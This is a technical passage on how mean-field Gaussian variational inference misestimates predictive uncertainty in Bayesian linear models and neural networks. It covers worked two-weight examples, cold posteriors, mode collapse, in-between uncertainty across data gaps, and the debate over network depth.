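$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both mean-field variances are 0.19, but the correct value is 1. The exact posterior is a narrow ridge along which the two weights rise and fall together, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ has a variance of only 0.2. If the weights were independent and each kept its correct variance, the difference would have a variance of 2, and most draws would land off the ridge, where the posterior density is low. A mean-field Gaussian cannot tilt to follow the ridge, so variational inference shrinks both variances to keep the draws near it.

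No diagonal covariance would remove the problem completely. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) proved in *An Ordering of Divergences for Variational Inference with Factorized Gaussian Approximations* that a diagonal Gaussian can match at most one of three measures of a correlated Gaussian's uncertainty: its variances, the diagonal of its precision matrix, or its entropy. In the example, setting both variances to 1 matches the true variances but makes the entropy too high by 0.83. Setting them to 0.19 matches the precisions but makes the entropy too low by the same amount. Setting them to 0.44 matches the entropy but neither of the other two measures.

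The entropy shortfall can be small even when the variances are badly wrong. For a Gaussian posterior, Margossian and Saul showed that the shortfall equals the minimised KL divergence. The smaller variances lower the entropy, but ignoring the correlations raises it, which partly offsets the loss. They examined a posterior in which every pair of weights has the same correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives mean-field variances that are 19% of the correct ones for two weights, 11% for ten weights, and close to 10% for a thousand. The entropy shortfall per weight falls from 0.41 to 0.17 and then to 0.004. The gap between the ELBO and its upper limit can therefore be very small per weight while every variance is about ten times too small.

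### From weights to predictions

Let the two weights belong to a linear model, $f_w(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The exact posterior variance of $f_w(x)$ is $x^{\top} C x$, and the mean-field variance is $0.19\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. Both distributions have the same centre, so their variances determine how much of the exact posterior a nominal 95% interval for $f_w(x)$ contains.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Share of exact posterior in the mean-field interval |
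|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46% |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.19 | 61% |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99% |

At (1, 1) the prediction is $w_1 + w_2$, which varies along the ridge. The mean-field interval extends 1.2 either side of the centre when it should extend 3.8. At (1, −1) the prediction is $w_1 - w_2$, which varies across the ridge, and the interval extends 1.2 when 0.9 would be enough. The two mean-field intervals have the same width because a Gaussian with independent weights of equal variance has the same spread in every direction.

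The approximation is overconfident for most inputs. It is too wide only within about 13 degrees of the line through (1, −1), which is where the data lie. Five measurements at (1, −1) would produce this posterior if their noise had a variance of about 1.06 and each weight had a prior variance of 1.9. These measurements constrain $w_1 - w_2$ but give no information about $w_1 + w_2$, whose variance stays at its prior value of 3.8. The posterior therefore allows large changes in the two weights as long as they change together.

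At (1, 1), the mean-field variance is a tenth of the prior variance, even though the measurements provide no information about the prediction there. A user would see a fairly confident prediction in a direction with no data and an overly cautious one where there are data.

### Why the excess variance falls on the training data

Odgers and colleagues showed that this pattern is general in Bayesian linear regression. They start from the eigenvectors of the posterior covariance, the perpendicular directions in which the posterior is stretched or squeezed. In the example these are (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to unit length, and the exact variances along them (the eigenvalues) are 1.9 and 0.1. The correct variance of a weight is a weighted arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues, while its mean-field variance is the harmonic mean with the same weighting. Here the arithmetic mean is 1 and the harmonic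 mean is 0.19. Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so one well-determined direction can lower the mean-field variance of every weight that contributes to it.

Their next result concerns the ratio of mean-field to exact predictive variance. Averaged over all the eigenvectors, this ratio is always exactly 1. In the example it is 0.1 along (1, 1) and 1.9 along (1, −1). The reason lies in the overall scale of the approximation. If one multiplies every mean-field variance by a factor $c$, the part of the divergence that changes is

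$$\frac{1}{2}\bigl(c\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda\Sigma) - P \log c\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the diagonal covariance of the approximation, $P$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{Tr}$ denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. At the optimum no rescaling can help, so the minimum must be at $c = 1$, which requires $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda\Sigma) = P$. This trace is also the sum of the $P$ variance ratios. Any direction in which the approximation is too narrow must therefore have a counterpart in which it is too wide.

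An average over eigenvectors gives each direction equal importance, but real inputs are not spread equally over all directions. For inputs that are, the mean-field variance is too small on average, because the average is then proportional to the sum of the weight variances (2 for the exact posterior in the example and 0.38 for the approximation). For inputs distributed like the training data, Odgers and colleagues proved the reverse. If every weight has prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ and the noise has variance $s^2$, the average predictive variances over the $N$ training inputs are

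$$\text{exact: } \frac{s^2}{N}\Bigl(P - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,C}{\sigma_0^2}\Bigr), \qquad \text{mean-field: } \frac{s^2}{N}\Bigl(P - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma}{\sigma_0^2}\Bigr).$$

Mean-field inference shrinks the weight variances, so its trace is never larger than the exact trace. The two averages differ only in the trace, so the mean-field average is at least as large as the exact one.

The excess can be serious when a model has many more weights than the data can determine, as neural networks usually do. Most of the posterior then still has its prior variance, so $\mathrm{Tr}\,C / \sigma_0^2$ is close to $P$ and the exact average is small. The mean-field average can be much larger.

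### Two weights and 1,024 weights

Odgers and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which all the training inputs lie on the line where every coordinate is equal. The data then inform only one direction in weight space, and all the others keep their prior variance. The information from the data is spread equally over the $P$ diagonal entries of the precision matrix, so each weight's entry increases by only $1/P$ of the total.

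If the prior variance is 1 and the exact posterior variance along the data line is 0.01, a model with two weights has a mean-field variance of 0.020 for any input of unit length. This is twice the correct value on the data line and about a fiftieth of the correct value at right angles to it. With 1,024 weights instead of two, the mean-field variance is 0.91. This is about 91 times too large on the data line, as though the model had learned hardly anything, but only 9% too small at right angles to it.

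In experiments by Odgers and colleagues, the mean-field prediction on the data line was close to the exact prediction with two weights and almost indistinguishable from the prior with 1,024. They also proved that the mean-field variance tends to the prior variance as the number of weights grows. The proof assumes that the exact variance along the data line does not shrink as coordinates are added. If every coordinate stayed the same size, the inputs would get longer and more informative, and each weight would keep its share of the information.

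They also tested less artificial cases, since real data rarely lie on one line. They fitted a smooth oscillating curve with a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions, a model that is still linear in its weights. The exact posterior gave nearly the same interval with 16 bumps as with 1,024, but the mean-field interval was about right with 16 and much too wide with 1,024.

They then used 500 bumps on regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They sorted each dataset by one input variable and cut off a test set that lay outside the training range. They split the rest at random into training data and a second test set. Over 15 such splits, they looked for the scaling factor on the mean-field covariance that brought its predictions closest to the exact ones. By every measure of closeness and on every dataset, the best factor was below 1 for the training data and the random test set.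 Data outside the training range always needed a larger factor, often above 1.

### How far this carries over to networks

The variance formula and the average ratio of 1 require only a Gaussian posterior. The results about predictions at particular inputs also require the predictions to be linear in the weights, and the training-input theorem further assumes a known noise level and the same prior variance for every weight. A neural network satisfies none of these assumptions exactly.

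The linear analysis carries over partly to neural networks. For small changes in the weights, a network's output changes approximately linearly, with the gradient of the output with respect to the weights taking the place of the input $x$. If the posterior is narrow enough for this approximation to hold across its whole width, the same algebra applies to directions of the gradient. The distance between two inputs may then be a poor guide to how similar their gradients are. The approximation breaks down when the posterior is wide. In nonlinear networks, a mean-field Gaussian can also underestimate uncertainty in gaps between clusters of data, for reasons that the linear analysis does not cover.

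This work contains little direct evidence from networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two mean-field networks of depth 2 on points from a sine-like curve, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both mean curves fitted reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider intervals around the data. The linear theory predicts this difference, and they describe the result as preliminary. They did not compute the exact posterior for either network, so it is unclear how much of the extra width was error.

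Ries found very wide variational intervals with 50 hidden units, which supports the same conclusion. The study used MCMC as a reference, but poor convergence could explain part of the excess width. In some mean-field networks with very wide layers, the predictions return to the prior, which affects the centre of the interval as well as its width.

### Cold posteriors

Practitioners have often found that a Bayesian network predicts better if they make its posterior artificially narrow. They raise the posterior density to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is called the temperature, and normalise it again:

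$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}.$$

A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which concentrates around the most probable weights. The resulting improvement in predictions is known as the cold posterior effect. It is puzzling because Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. Other researchers have attributed it to a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data). Odgers and colleagues add an explanation that applies even if the model is correct. The mean-field approximation is too uncertain near the training data, and most test sets resemble the training data, so cooling improves predictions by reducing the excess uncertainty.

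In the linear model, fitting the mean-field Gaussian to the cold posterior instead of the exact one leaves the Gaussian's mean unchanged and multiplies its covariance by $T$. In the two-weight example, the mean-field predictive variance is 0.38 at both (1, −1) and (1, 1). It should be 0.2 at (1, −1), which requires a temperature of 0.53, and 3.8 at (1, 1), which requires a temperature of 10. Cooling to 0.53 corrects the interval at (1, −1) but shrinks the one at (1, 1), which then contains 35% of the exact posterior instead of 46%. Heating to 10 corrects the interval at (1, 1) but makes the variance at (1, −1) 19 times too large. A single temperature rescales all predictive variances by the same factor, so it cannot correct variances that are too large at one input and too small at another.

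The optimal temperature also depends on the size of the model. For test points on the data line, Odgers and colleagues found that it was far lower with 1,024 weights than with two, and that using it gave a far larger gain. For test points at right angles to the line, the two-weight model needed a temperature above 1, while the 1,024-weight model needed almost no correction.

With 1,024 weights, they also found that cooling too much harmed the test log-likelihood less than not cooling at all. In the limit of zero temperature, the model uses only the most probable weight vector, which predicted new measurements on the data line much better than the uncorrected mean-field posterior did. But a function interval at zero temperature has no width, so it contains the true curve only if the prediction is exactly right. A practitioner who chooses the temperature by test log-likelihood could therefore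 get good predictions but useless function intervals.

Cooling and lowering the KL weight are both common ways to sharpen a posterior, but they have different effects. A KL weight of $T$ raises only the likelihood to the power $1/T$ and leaves the prior unchanged. This is called tempering, and it moves the mean as well as reducing the variance, because it gives the data more weight relative to the prior. If the prior is Gaussian, using a KL weight of $T$ and multiplying the prior variance by $T$ reproduces the cold posterior.

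### Whether more data would help

Wang and Blei (2018), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, studied variational approximations as the dataset grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. They assumed that the data can eventually distinguish the true parameter values from all others, and that the log-likelihood (or their variational version of it, for models with hidden variables) is approximately quadratic near the truth. Under these and some technical conditions, the approximation concentrates on the true values. A full-covariance Gaussian also recovers the limiting covariance of the exact posterior. A mean-field Gaussian has the right centre, but its variances are again the inverses of the diagonal entries of the precision matrix.

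More data therefore make the mean-field Gaussian narrower without correcting its shape. If the correlation between two weights remains 0.9 as the data grow, each mean-field variance remains 19% of what it should be. In a correct model of this kind, exact credible intervals have the right coverage in the limit of infinite data, so the posterior shares in the table above become coverage rates. A nominal 95% interval for either weight would then contain the true value 61% of the time.

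In the linear model with a fixed number of weights, the excess variance at the training inputs disappears as data accumulate, provided the inputs vary in every direction. Both traces in the formulas above shrink towards zero, so the two averages approach the same value, $s^2 P / N$. In large samples the mean-field variance is about right on average over the training distribution, but it is still too small in the directions where the inputs vary least.

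Wang and Blei's theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, does not change the network's output, so no amount of data can distinguish the two weight vectors. Networks also often have more weights than observations, whereas the theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow without limit.

For non-Gaussian posteriors, the evidence is mostly empirical. Margossian and Saul fitted mean-field Gaussians to the posteriors of five statistical models, none of them a neural network, with 3 to 305 unknowns. They compared the fitted variances with those from 16,000 MCMC draws. In a model of test results from eight schools, some of the fitted variances were too large, which can't happen with a Gaussian posterior. But in all five models the ratio of MCMC variance to fitted variance averaged more than 1, and the average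 was close to what the Gaussian formula predicts. They also fitted a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, and there the fit underestimated the variance by far more than the formula predicts.

### Two peaks and a full covariance matrix

A full-covariance Gaussian can represent correlations between weights, so it reproduces a Gaussian posterior exactly. It can still be too narrow if the posterior has more than one peak. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) gives an example with two weights, whose posterior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians. These are centred at $(m, m)$ and $(-m, -m)$, and each has variance 1 in every direction.

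With $m = 3$, each weight has a variance of 10 under the whole mixture, and the correlation between the weights is again 0.9. A Gaussian with this covariance would stretch across both peaks, but it would put much of its mass between them, where the posterior density is very low. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a KL divergence of about 2.2. A round Gaussian centred on one peak has a divergence of only about 0.69, which is $\log 2$ because that peak holds half the posterior mass. Variational inference therefore fits a single peak, even when the covariance matrix is unrestricted.

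The fitted Gaussian gives each weight a variance of about 1 instead of 10. Its 95% interval for either weight contains about 48% of the exact posterior probability, because it covers most of one peak and almost none of the other. For the sum of the two weights, the fitted variance is 2 and the correct variance is 38.

Sheng and colleagues proved that a mean-field approximation must behave like this when two peaks are far enough apart along at least two of the weight axes. Their theorem applies to any approximating distribution with independent weights, even if its factors are not Gaussian. In the limit of complete separation, the best approximation of two peaks with the same shape lies entirely on the larger one, even if that peak holds only 51% of the posterior. Sheng and colleagues propose rotating the axes before fitting. In the example, one rotated axis runs through both peaks, and the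 posterior is exactly the product of a two-peaked distribution along that axis and a Gaussian across it. This remedy does not work for a full-covariance Gaussian, which can already rotate but has only one peak.

The effect on a network's predictions is harder to determine. Many of the peaks in a network's posterior differ only in the order of the hidden units and represent the same curves. If a Gaussian covers one of these peaks, missing the others does not affect its predictions. The function interval becomes too narrow only if the missing peaks represent different curves.

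A full-covariance Gaussian is accurate under some conditions. Katsevich and Rigollet (2024), in *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference*, proved bounds on its error for posteriors with one dominant peak and sufficiently smooth log densities. The bounds are small when the square of the number of weights is well below the number of observations. For the toy network with 151 weights, this requires many more than 22,801 observations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a Gaussian may be accurate with fewer. Katsevich and Rigollet do not expect a Gaussian to approximate an arbitrary posterior with several peaks.

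When two peaks are equally good, the objective favours neither. In Sheng and colleagues' experiment with $m = 3$, the starting values determined which peak the mean-field approximation settled on. If the peaks represent different curves, two runs on the same data can give different function intervals, both too narrow.

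## Why uncertainty can fail to grow between clusters of data

Suppose the training inputs form two clusters with a gap between them. Many curves can pass through both clusters and take different paths across the gap, so the function interval should be wider in the gap than at the clusters. Researchers call this in-between uncertainty, and mean-field networks often lack it. The linear analysis cannot explain why, because in a model that is linear in its inputs, even the exact posterior variance $x^{\top}Cx$ between two inputs never exceeds the larger of its values at those inputs, whereas a neural network's exact posterior variance can.

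The fitted curve can also easily be wrong in a gap, where there are no measurements to constrain it. Suppose its fitted standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters and stays at 0.1 between them. The 95% function interval then extends about 0.2 either side of the curve all the way across the gap. If the true curve is 0.5 away from the fitted one in the middle, it lies far outside the interval, and there are no training points there to reveal the error.

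The usual benchmarks rarely expose this failure, as Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The test set in these benchmarks is a random sample of the full dataset, so most test inputs have training inputs nearby.

### Why a gap requires correlated weights

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the difficulty. The unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes $f(x) = w\max(0, x - k)$, which is flat up to a kink at $k$ and then rises with slope $w$. The data consist of many measurements near (−1, 0) and many near (1, 1).

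A curve with its kink anywhere between the two clusters fits the data if its slope brings it up to 1 at $x = 1$. A kink at −0.5 needs a slope of 0.67, and a kink at 0.5 needs a slope of 2. At $x = 0$, the first curve equals 0.33 and the second equals 0. The posterior should include both curves, so the slope $w$ must rise with the kink position $k$.

A mean-field Gaussian treats the two weights as independent, so if it allows both kinks and both slopes, it also allows the mismatched pairs. A kink at −0.5 with a slope of 2 gives a height of 3 at $x = 1$, and a kink at 0.5 with a slope of 0.67 gives 0.33, but the data require 1. The approximation must either fit the data badly or make both weights nearly certain, which removes the uncertainty in the gap. Foong, Li and colleagues make the same argument with two hidden units, where changing one kink requires compensating changes in the other weights.

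### A bound for networks with one hidden layer

Foong and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem about fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width. Assume a mean-field Gaussian over all the weights and biases. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$, and a third input $r$ on the straight line segment between them. Suppose that one of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are.
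- The segment crosses the plane on which one input coordinate is zero, at right angles to it, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$ are.

Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(r) \le \mathrm{Var}\,f(p) + \mathrm{Var}\,f(q).$$

If the variance is 0.01 at both ends, it can be at most 0.02 at $r$. The standard deviation is therefore 0.1 at the ends and at most 0.14 at $r$, so the 95% interval for the function can widen only from ±0.20 to ±0.28. In the example above, the true curve was 0.5 from the fitted one, so even the widest interval the theorem allows would miss it.

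The theorem concerns only the Gaussian family, not the data, the prior or the objective, so its bound still holds with a better optimiser, another KL weight or different starting values. Under the theorem's conditions, a one-hidden-layer mean-field network with low uncertainty at both clusters must also have fairly low uncertainty between them.

The conditions restrict where the bound applies. In one dimension, with $p = -2$ and $q = 1$, the bound covers inputs from −1 to 1 but not those between −2 and −1. If both clusters lie on the same side of zero, it covers none of the gap. Practitioners usually shift the inputs to have mean zero, which often puts the origin between the clusters.

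The bound also weakens as the number of input variables grows. Foong and colleagues applied it repeatedly to show that the variance anywhere in a cube centred on the origin is at most the sum of the variances at its corners. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, so if the variance at each is 0.01, the bound inside is 10.24, which allows a standard deviation of 3.2. The bound along a line through the origin stays just as tight in ten dimensions, but few test inputs lie exactly on a line between two training inputs.

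### Where independence enters the proof

The proof splits the variance with the law of total variance. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and biases of the first layer, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid \theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl[\mathbb{E}(f(x) \mid \theta)\bigr].$$

The first term is the variance from the output weights when the first layer is fixed, averaged over first layers. The second is the variance from the first layer after averaging over the output weights.

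Start with the first term. Hidden unit $i$ receives an input $a_i(x)$, which is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0, a_i(x))$. The network multiplies this by an output weight $v_i$, sums over the units and adds a bias $b$. Because the output weights are independent, their variances simply add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid \theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(v_i)\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b).$$

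Each squared term is zero on one side of the unit's kink and a rising parabola on the other. It is therefore convex, meaning that between any two inputs it stays on or below the straight line joining its values there. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, so the first term is convex too. Across a gap in the data, it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

Correlations between the output weights would add terms of the form $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_i, v_j)\max(0, a_i)\max(0, a_j)$, which can be negative. For example, three hidden units might output $\max(0, x+1)$, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-1)$, and have output weights with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1. If the weights are independent, the variance of the curve is 0 at $x = -1$, 1 at $x = 0$ and 8 at $x = 1$. If the weights are instead $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is a single standard normal variable, each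 weight has the same variance as before, but the variance of the curve at those points is 0, 1 and 0. Every draw is then a triangular bump of random height, so the curve is uncertain between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ but certain at both points.

Different hidden units have independent first-layer weights, so the second term equals $\sum_i m_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\max(0, a_i(x))]$, where $m_i$ is the mean of output weight $v_i$. These variances are not convex in general, but on the lines that the theorem covers, the variance of $a_i$ is the same at equal distances either side of the origin or plane. Foong and colleagues use this symmetry to show that if a unit's mean input rises from $p$ towards $q$, the unit's variance at $r$ cannot exceed its variance at $q$. If the mean input falls, the variance at $r$ cannot exceed the variance at $p$. A network can contain both kinds of unit, so the bound is the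 sum of the two end variances rather than the larger one.

Foong, Li and colleagues tested the role of the output weights using a network with one input and two clusters of data. They first trained a mean-field Gaussian over all the weights, and the resulting variance was convex across the gap between the clusters. The variance was also convex when they fixed the first layer and kept a mean-field Gaussian over only the output weights. They then computed the exact posterior over the output weights, including their correlations, with the first layer still fixed, and the uncertainty increased in the gap.

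The theorem covers only ReLU units, but the failure also occurs with other units. On noisy points from a sine wave, a mean-field network with 50 smooth tanh units had intervals of similar width in the gap and at the data. HMC and a full-covariance Gaussian both gave wider intervals in the gap, although the full-covariance intervals were slightly too wide at the data. In earlier work, a mean-field network of bump-shaped units did show in-between uncertainty, an apparent exception. Each of those units affects the curve only locally, so its weights can vary without worsening the fit elsewhere.

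### What a second hidden layer makes possible

The restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that a mean-field ReLU network with two hidden layers can simultaneously approximate any continuous mean function $g(x)$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h(x)$, to within any positive tolerance, throughout a closed and bounded region of inputs.

The construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

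1. Make the weights below these units almost certain, so that each unit's output is nearly a fixed function of $x$.
2. Use the first unit for the mean. Its output follows $g(x)$, shifted up so that it is never negative, and its output weight is close to 1. The output bias removes the shift.
3. Make the second unit's output follow $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and give its output weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

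The sampled curve is then approximately $g(x) + z\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $z$ is standard normal. Its mean is $g(x)$ and its variance is $h(x)$, so the interval can be narrow at the clusters and as wide as required between them. The first layer must have enough units to approximate both functions.

Matching the mean and variance does not reproduce the exact posterior over curves. In this construction, every sampled curve differs from the mean by a multiple of the same shape, whereas real uncertainty about a gap would include curves that cross it in many different ways.

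The theorem also doesn't establish which Gaussian maximises the ELBO, and a Gaussian that gives the right intervals can still have a poor ELBO. Extra variance in the gap doesn't increase the expected log-likelihood, while the KL term grows with every weight that the construction makes nearly certain. With a standard normal prior, reducing one weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 adds about 4.1 to the KL term. For a network with one input, 50 units in the first hidden layer and two in the second, the construction must narrow 204 of the 205 weights and biases. Reducing all 204 standard deviations to 0.01 would add about 840, plus any increase from moving the means.

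To separate the limits of the approximation from the effect of the objective, Foong and colleagues trained networks of width 50 without the ELBO. They instead fitted the networks to the mean and variance of a Gaussian process at 40 inputs across two clusters and the gap between them. With one hidden layer, a mean-field network trained to match the variance underestimated it near the origin and overestimated it further out. With two hidden layers, the network matched both the mean and the variance. But when they started ELBO training from a well-calibrated solution of this kind, the in-between uncertainty disappeared, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

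### The overconfidence ratio at different depths

The comparison with HMC and the limiting Gaussian process, in which the mean-field interval stayed narrow between two clusters, used one hidden layer. To see whether depth would help, Foong and colleagues repeated it with up to ten hidden layers of 50 units. The clusters were centred near (−1, −1) and (1, 1) in a two-dimensional input space. At 300 inputs along the line joining them, they computed the overconfidence ratio

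$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{GP}}\,f(x)}{\mathrm{Var}_q\,f(x)}},$$

which is the limiting Gaussian process's standard deviation divided by that of the fitted approximation. A ratio of 1 means that the two are equally uncertain. If the ratio is 10 and the two distributions have the same centre, a nominal 95% interval from the approximation contains only about 16% of the reference distribution.

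Between the clusters, the mean-field ratio was often around ten. At the clusters it was somewhat below 1, so the intervals there were too wide. Adding layers did not remove either error. The linear models that Odgers and colleagues analysed show a similar pattern.

The size of the ratio depends on the prior. In the main experiment, the prior standard deviation of the curve at the clusters was between 10 and 15, while the measurement noise was 0.1, so the reference could become very uncertain in the gap. With a narrower prior, the mean-field approximation was less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them, especially in deeper networks. The factor of ten is therefore specific to this setting and not a general correction for mean-field intervals.

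The reference is also less certain for deeper networks. HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, but the researchers did not run it on deeper networks because they could not be sure it would converge. Beyond two layers, the ratios compare a network of width 50 with an infinitely wide one, so part of the difference could come from the width.

The problem also occurs along lines that do not pass through the origin. Foong and colleagues also placed pairs of clusters at random in a five-dimensional input space, where the theorem does not bound the variance along the line between them. With one hidden layer, the mean-field interval was often narrower between the clusters than at them. With three hidden layers, it was still too narrow between the clusters, or as wide at the clusters as between them.

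### Gaps in real datasets

Foong, Li and colleagues created gaps in the UCI regression datasets by sorting each dataset by one input variable and holding out the middle third as a test set. They trained on the rest and repeated this for every input variable. The mean-field network performed reasonably well on most of the nine datasets but failed badly on two. The table gives the average test log-likelihood (higher is better) of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

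| Method | Energy, random test set | Energy, middle third | Naval, random test set | Naval, middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable weight vector | −1.02 | −67.81 | 5.75 | −885.51 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | −0.75 | −42.43 | 6.04 | −1,961.52 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | −1.42 | −16.35 | 3.82 | −2.01 |

On the random test sets, the mean-field Gaussian had the best score of the three methods. In the Naval gap, its score was about what a Gaussian prediction would get if every measurement were 60 predictive standard deviations from the predicted value. The single weight vector also failed there, so the networks' predictions must have been far off in the gap, and the mean-field intervals were far too narrow to reflect these errors. The full-covariance Gaussian did much better in the gap but worse on the random test set, probably because it was harder to optimise. The Energy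 scores varied widely between splits, with a standard error of 24 for the mean-field average, so the comparison on that dataset is less certain.

The Naval data, which concern the maintenance of ship propulsion plants, have 14 input variables and 11,934 points. Most of the variation lies along a single direction, so many points fall roughly between others. Foong and colleagues used this dataset to test active learning, in which an algorithm decides which points to label next. They started with five random points, then repeated two steps 50 times: training the model and adding the point where its predictions were most uncertain. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the added points chosen at random. The table shows the root mean squared error on held-out data, averaged over 20 runs. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

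| Model and choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Limiting Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field network, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field network, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Choosing the most uncertain points cut the Gaussian process's error by about two thirds. For the mean-field network with one hidden layer, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, which is hardly better than predicting the mean. After 50 rounds, this method had sampled heavily from clusters far from the origin and not at all from those nearest to it. The network's predictive uncertainty was nevertheless lowest in the central clusters and highest in the outer ones.

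The damage was smaller in deeper networks. With four hidden layers, the chosen points were as good as random ones, but partly because the error with random points had doubled. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers suspected that the deeper networks needed their own hyperparameters, and noted that the results depended on training with only 55 points. The reviewer also called Naval a slightly odd dataset, because networks with one hidden layer can fit it almost exactly. These objections weaken the evidence about deep networks more than the result for one hidden layer, where the theorem predicts a problem and the pattern of selected points is consistent with that prediction.

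### The dispute over depth

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the mean-field restriction matters much less in deep networks, because several layers of independent weights can behave like one layer of correlated weights.

Without nonlinearities, a deep network just multiplies its weight matrices together, and the entries of the product can be correlated even if the original weights are not. For example, if $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent with mean 1 and variances of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, the products $ab_1$ and $ab_2$ have a correlation of 0.89 because they share the factor $a$. Farquhar and colleagues proved that three layers of weights are enough for every pair of entries in the product matrix to be correlated. They extended this result to small regions of input space in networks whose units are piecewise linear and never output zero over a whole range,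 which excludes ordinary ReLUs. They did not show that depth can reproduce every pattern of correlations.

They also proved a stronger version of the two-layer theorem. With enough width and under some smoothness conditions, a mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate the whole predictive distribution at each input, not only its mean and variance. They acknowledge that the required weights may have a very low ELBO, so variational inference might not find them.

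Their experiments therefore looked at whether deep networks have posterior peaks that a mean-field Gaussian fits well. They ran HMC around one peak of the posterior for a two-class problem, using networks of different depths with about 1,000 weights each. They then fitted one full-covariance Gaussian and one diagonal Gaussian to the samples. The extra error from the diagonal Gaussian was large in shallow networks and almost vanished in deeper ones, although the HMC samples were less reliable in the deeper networks. On a small flower-classification dataset, full-covariance variational inference beat mean-field with one hidden layer but not with more.

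Farquhar and colleagues compiled results on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, for methods with diagonal covariance and methods that model some correlations. Accuracy and log-likelihood were similar, but results were mixed for calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. In one pair of methods, the diagonal one had the lower calibration error (0.029 against 0.080). But for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training, the diagonal version had about twice the calibration error of the version with correlations (0.046 against 0.020 in one network and 0.057 against 0.028 in another).

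The two groups' proofs do not conflict, and their experiments measured different things. Foong and colleagues compared the spread of the curve with that of the exact posterior under the same prior, on small regression problems. Farquhar and colleagues compared distributions over weights, and scores on classification tasks. A classifier can score well without any in-between uncertainty if its test images resemble its training images. A close match in weight space is more relevant, but it covers only one peak of the posterior and does not measure the interval at any given input. Farquhar and colleagues also gave a regression example in which the predictions of a mean-field network with three hidden layers did become more uncertain in a gap, though less so than with HMC. They adjusted the balance between prior and data to get this result, whereas Foong and colleagues used the standard ELBO.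 The example therefore shows that a deep mean-field network can have some in-between uncertainty, but not that ordinary training will produce it.

More recent work has not settled the question. Sheinkman and Wade varied the depth from one to six hidden layers of 20 units, using the oscillating curve from their tests of width. The accuracy and coverage of mean-field ReLU networks generally improved with depth, while HMC's accuracy got worse with ReLU units and did not improve with sigmoid units. These results support the case for depth, but the training inputs covered the whole range, so the experiment did not test a gap. The software also needed one initialisation rule for one or two layers and another for three or more, so the initialisation changed along with the depth.

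In the test beyond the training range, deeper mean-field ReLU networks became almost as accurate as HMC and had better uncertainty estimates. But HMC's intervals there were far too narrow, so improving on them is only weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates. A mean-field Gaussian can also handle predictions beyond the data more easily than predictions in a gap, because a convex variance can grow outwards from the data.

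*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes unstable training, poor predictions and poor calibration when mean-field inference is used in modern deep networks. It proposes instead a Gaussian with correlated weights that treats changes to the function near the training data separately from changes elsewhere. A mean-field Gaussian cannot make that separation directly, because the same independent weights control the function at the clusters and in the gap between them.

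## When the interval has the wrong centre

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, a mean-field Gaussian has the same centre as the exact posterior, so only the width of its intervals can be wrong. In a neural network, which multiplies the weights of successive layers, the fitted mean can be wrong as well. An interval around a wrong mean can miss the true curve even if it is much wider than the exact interval.

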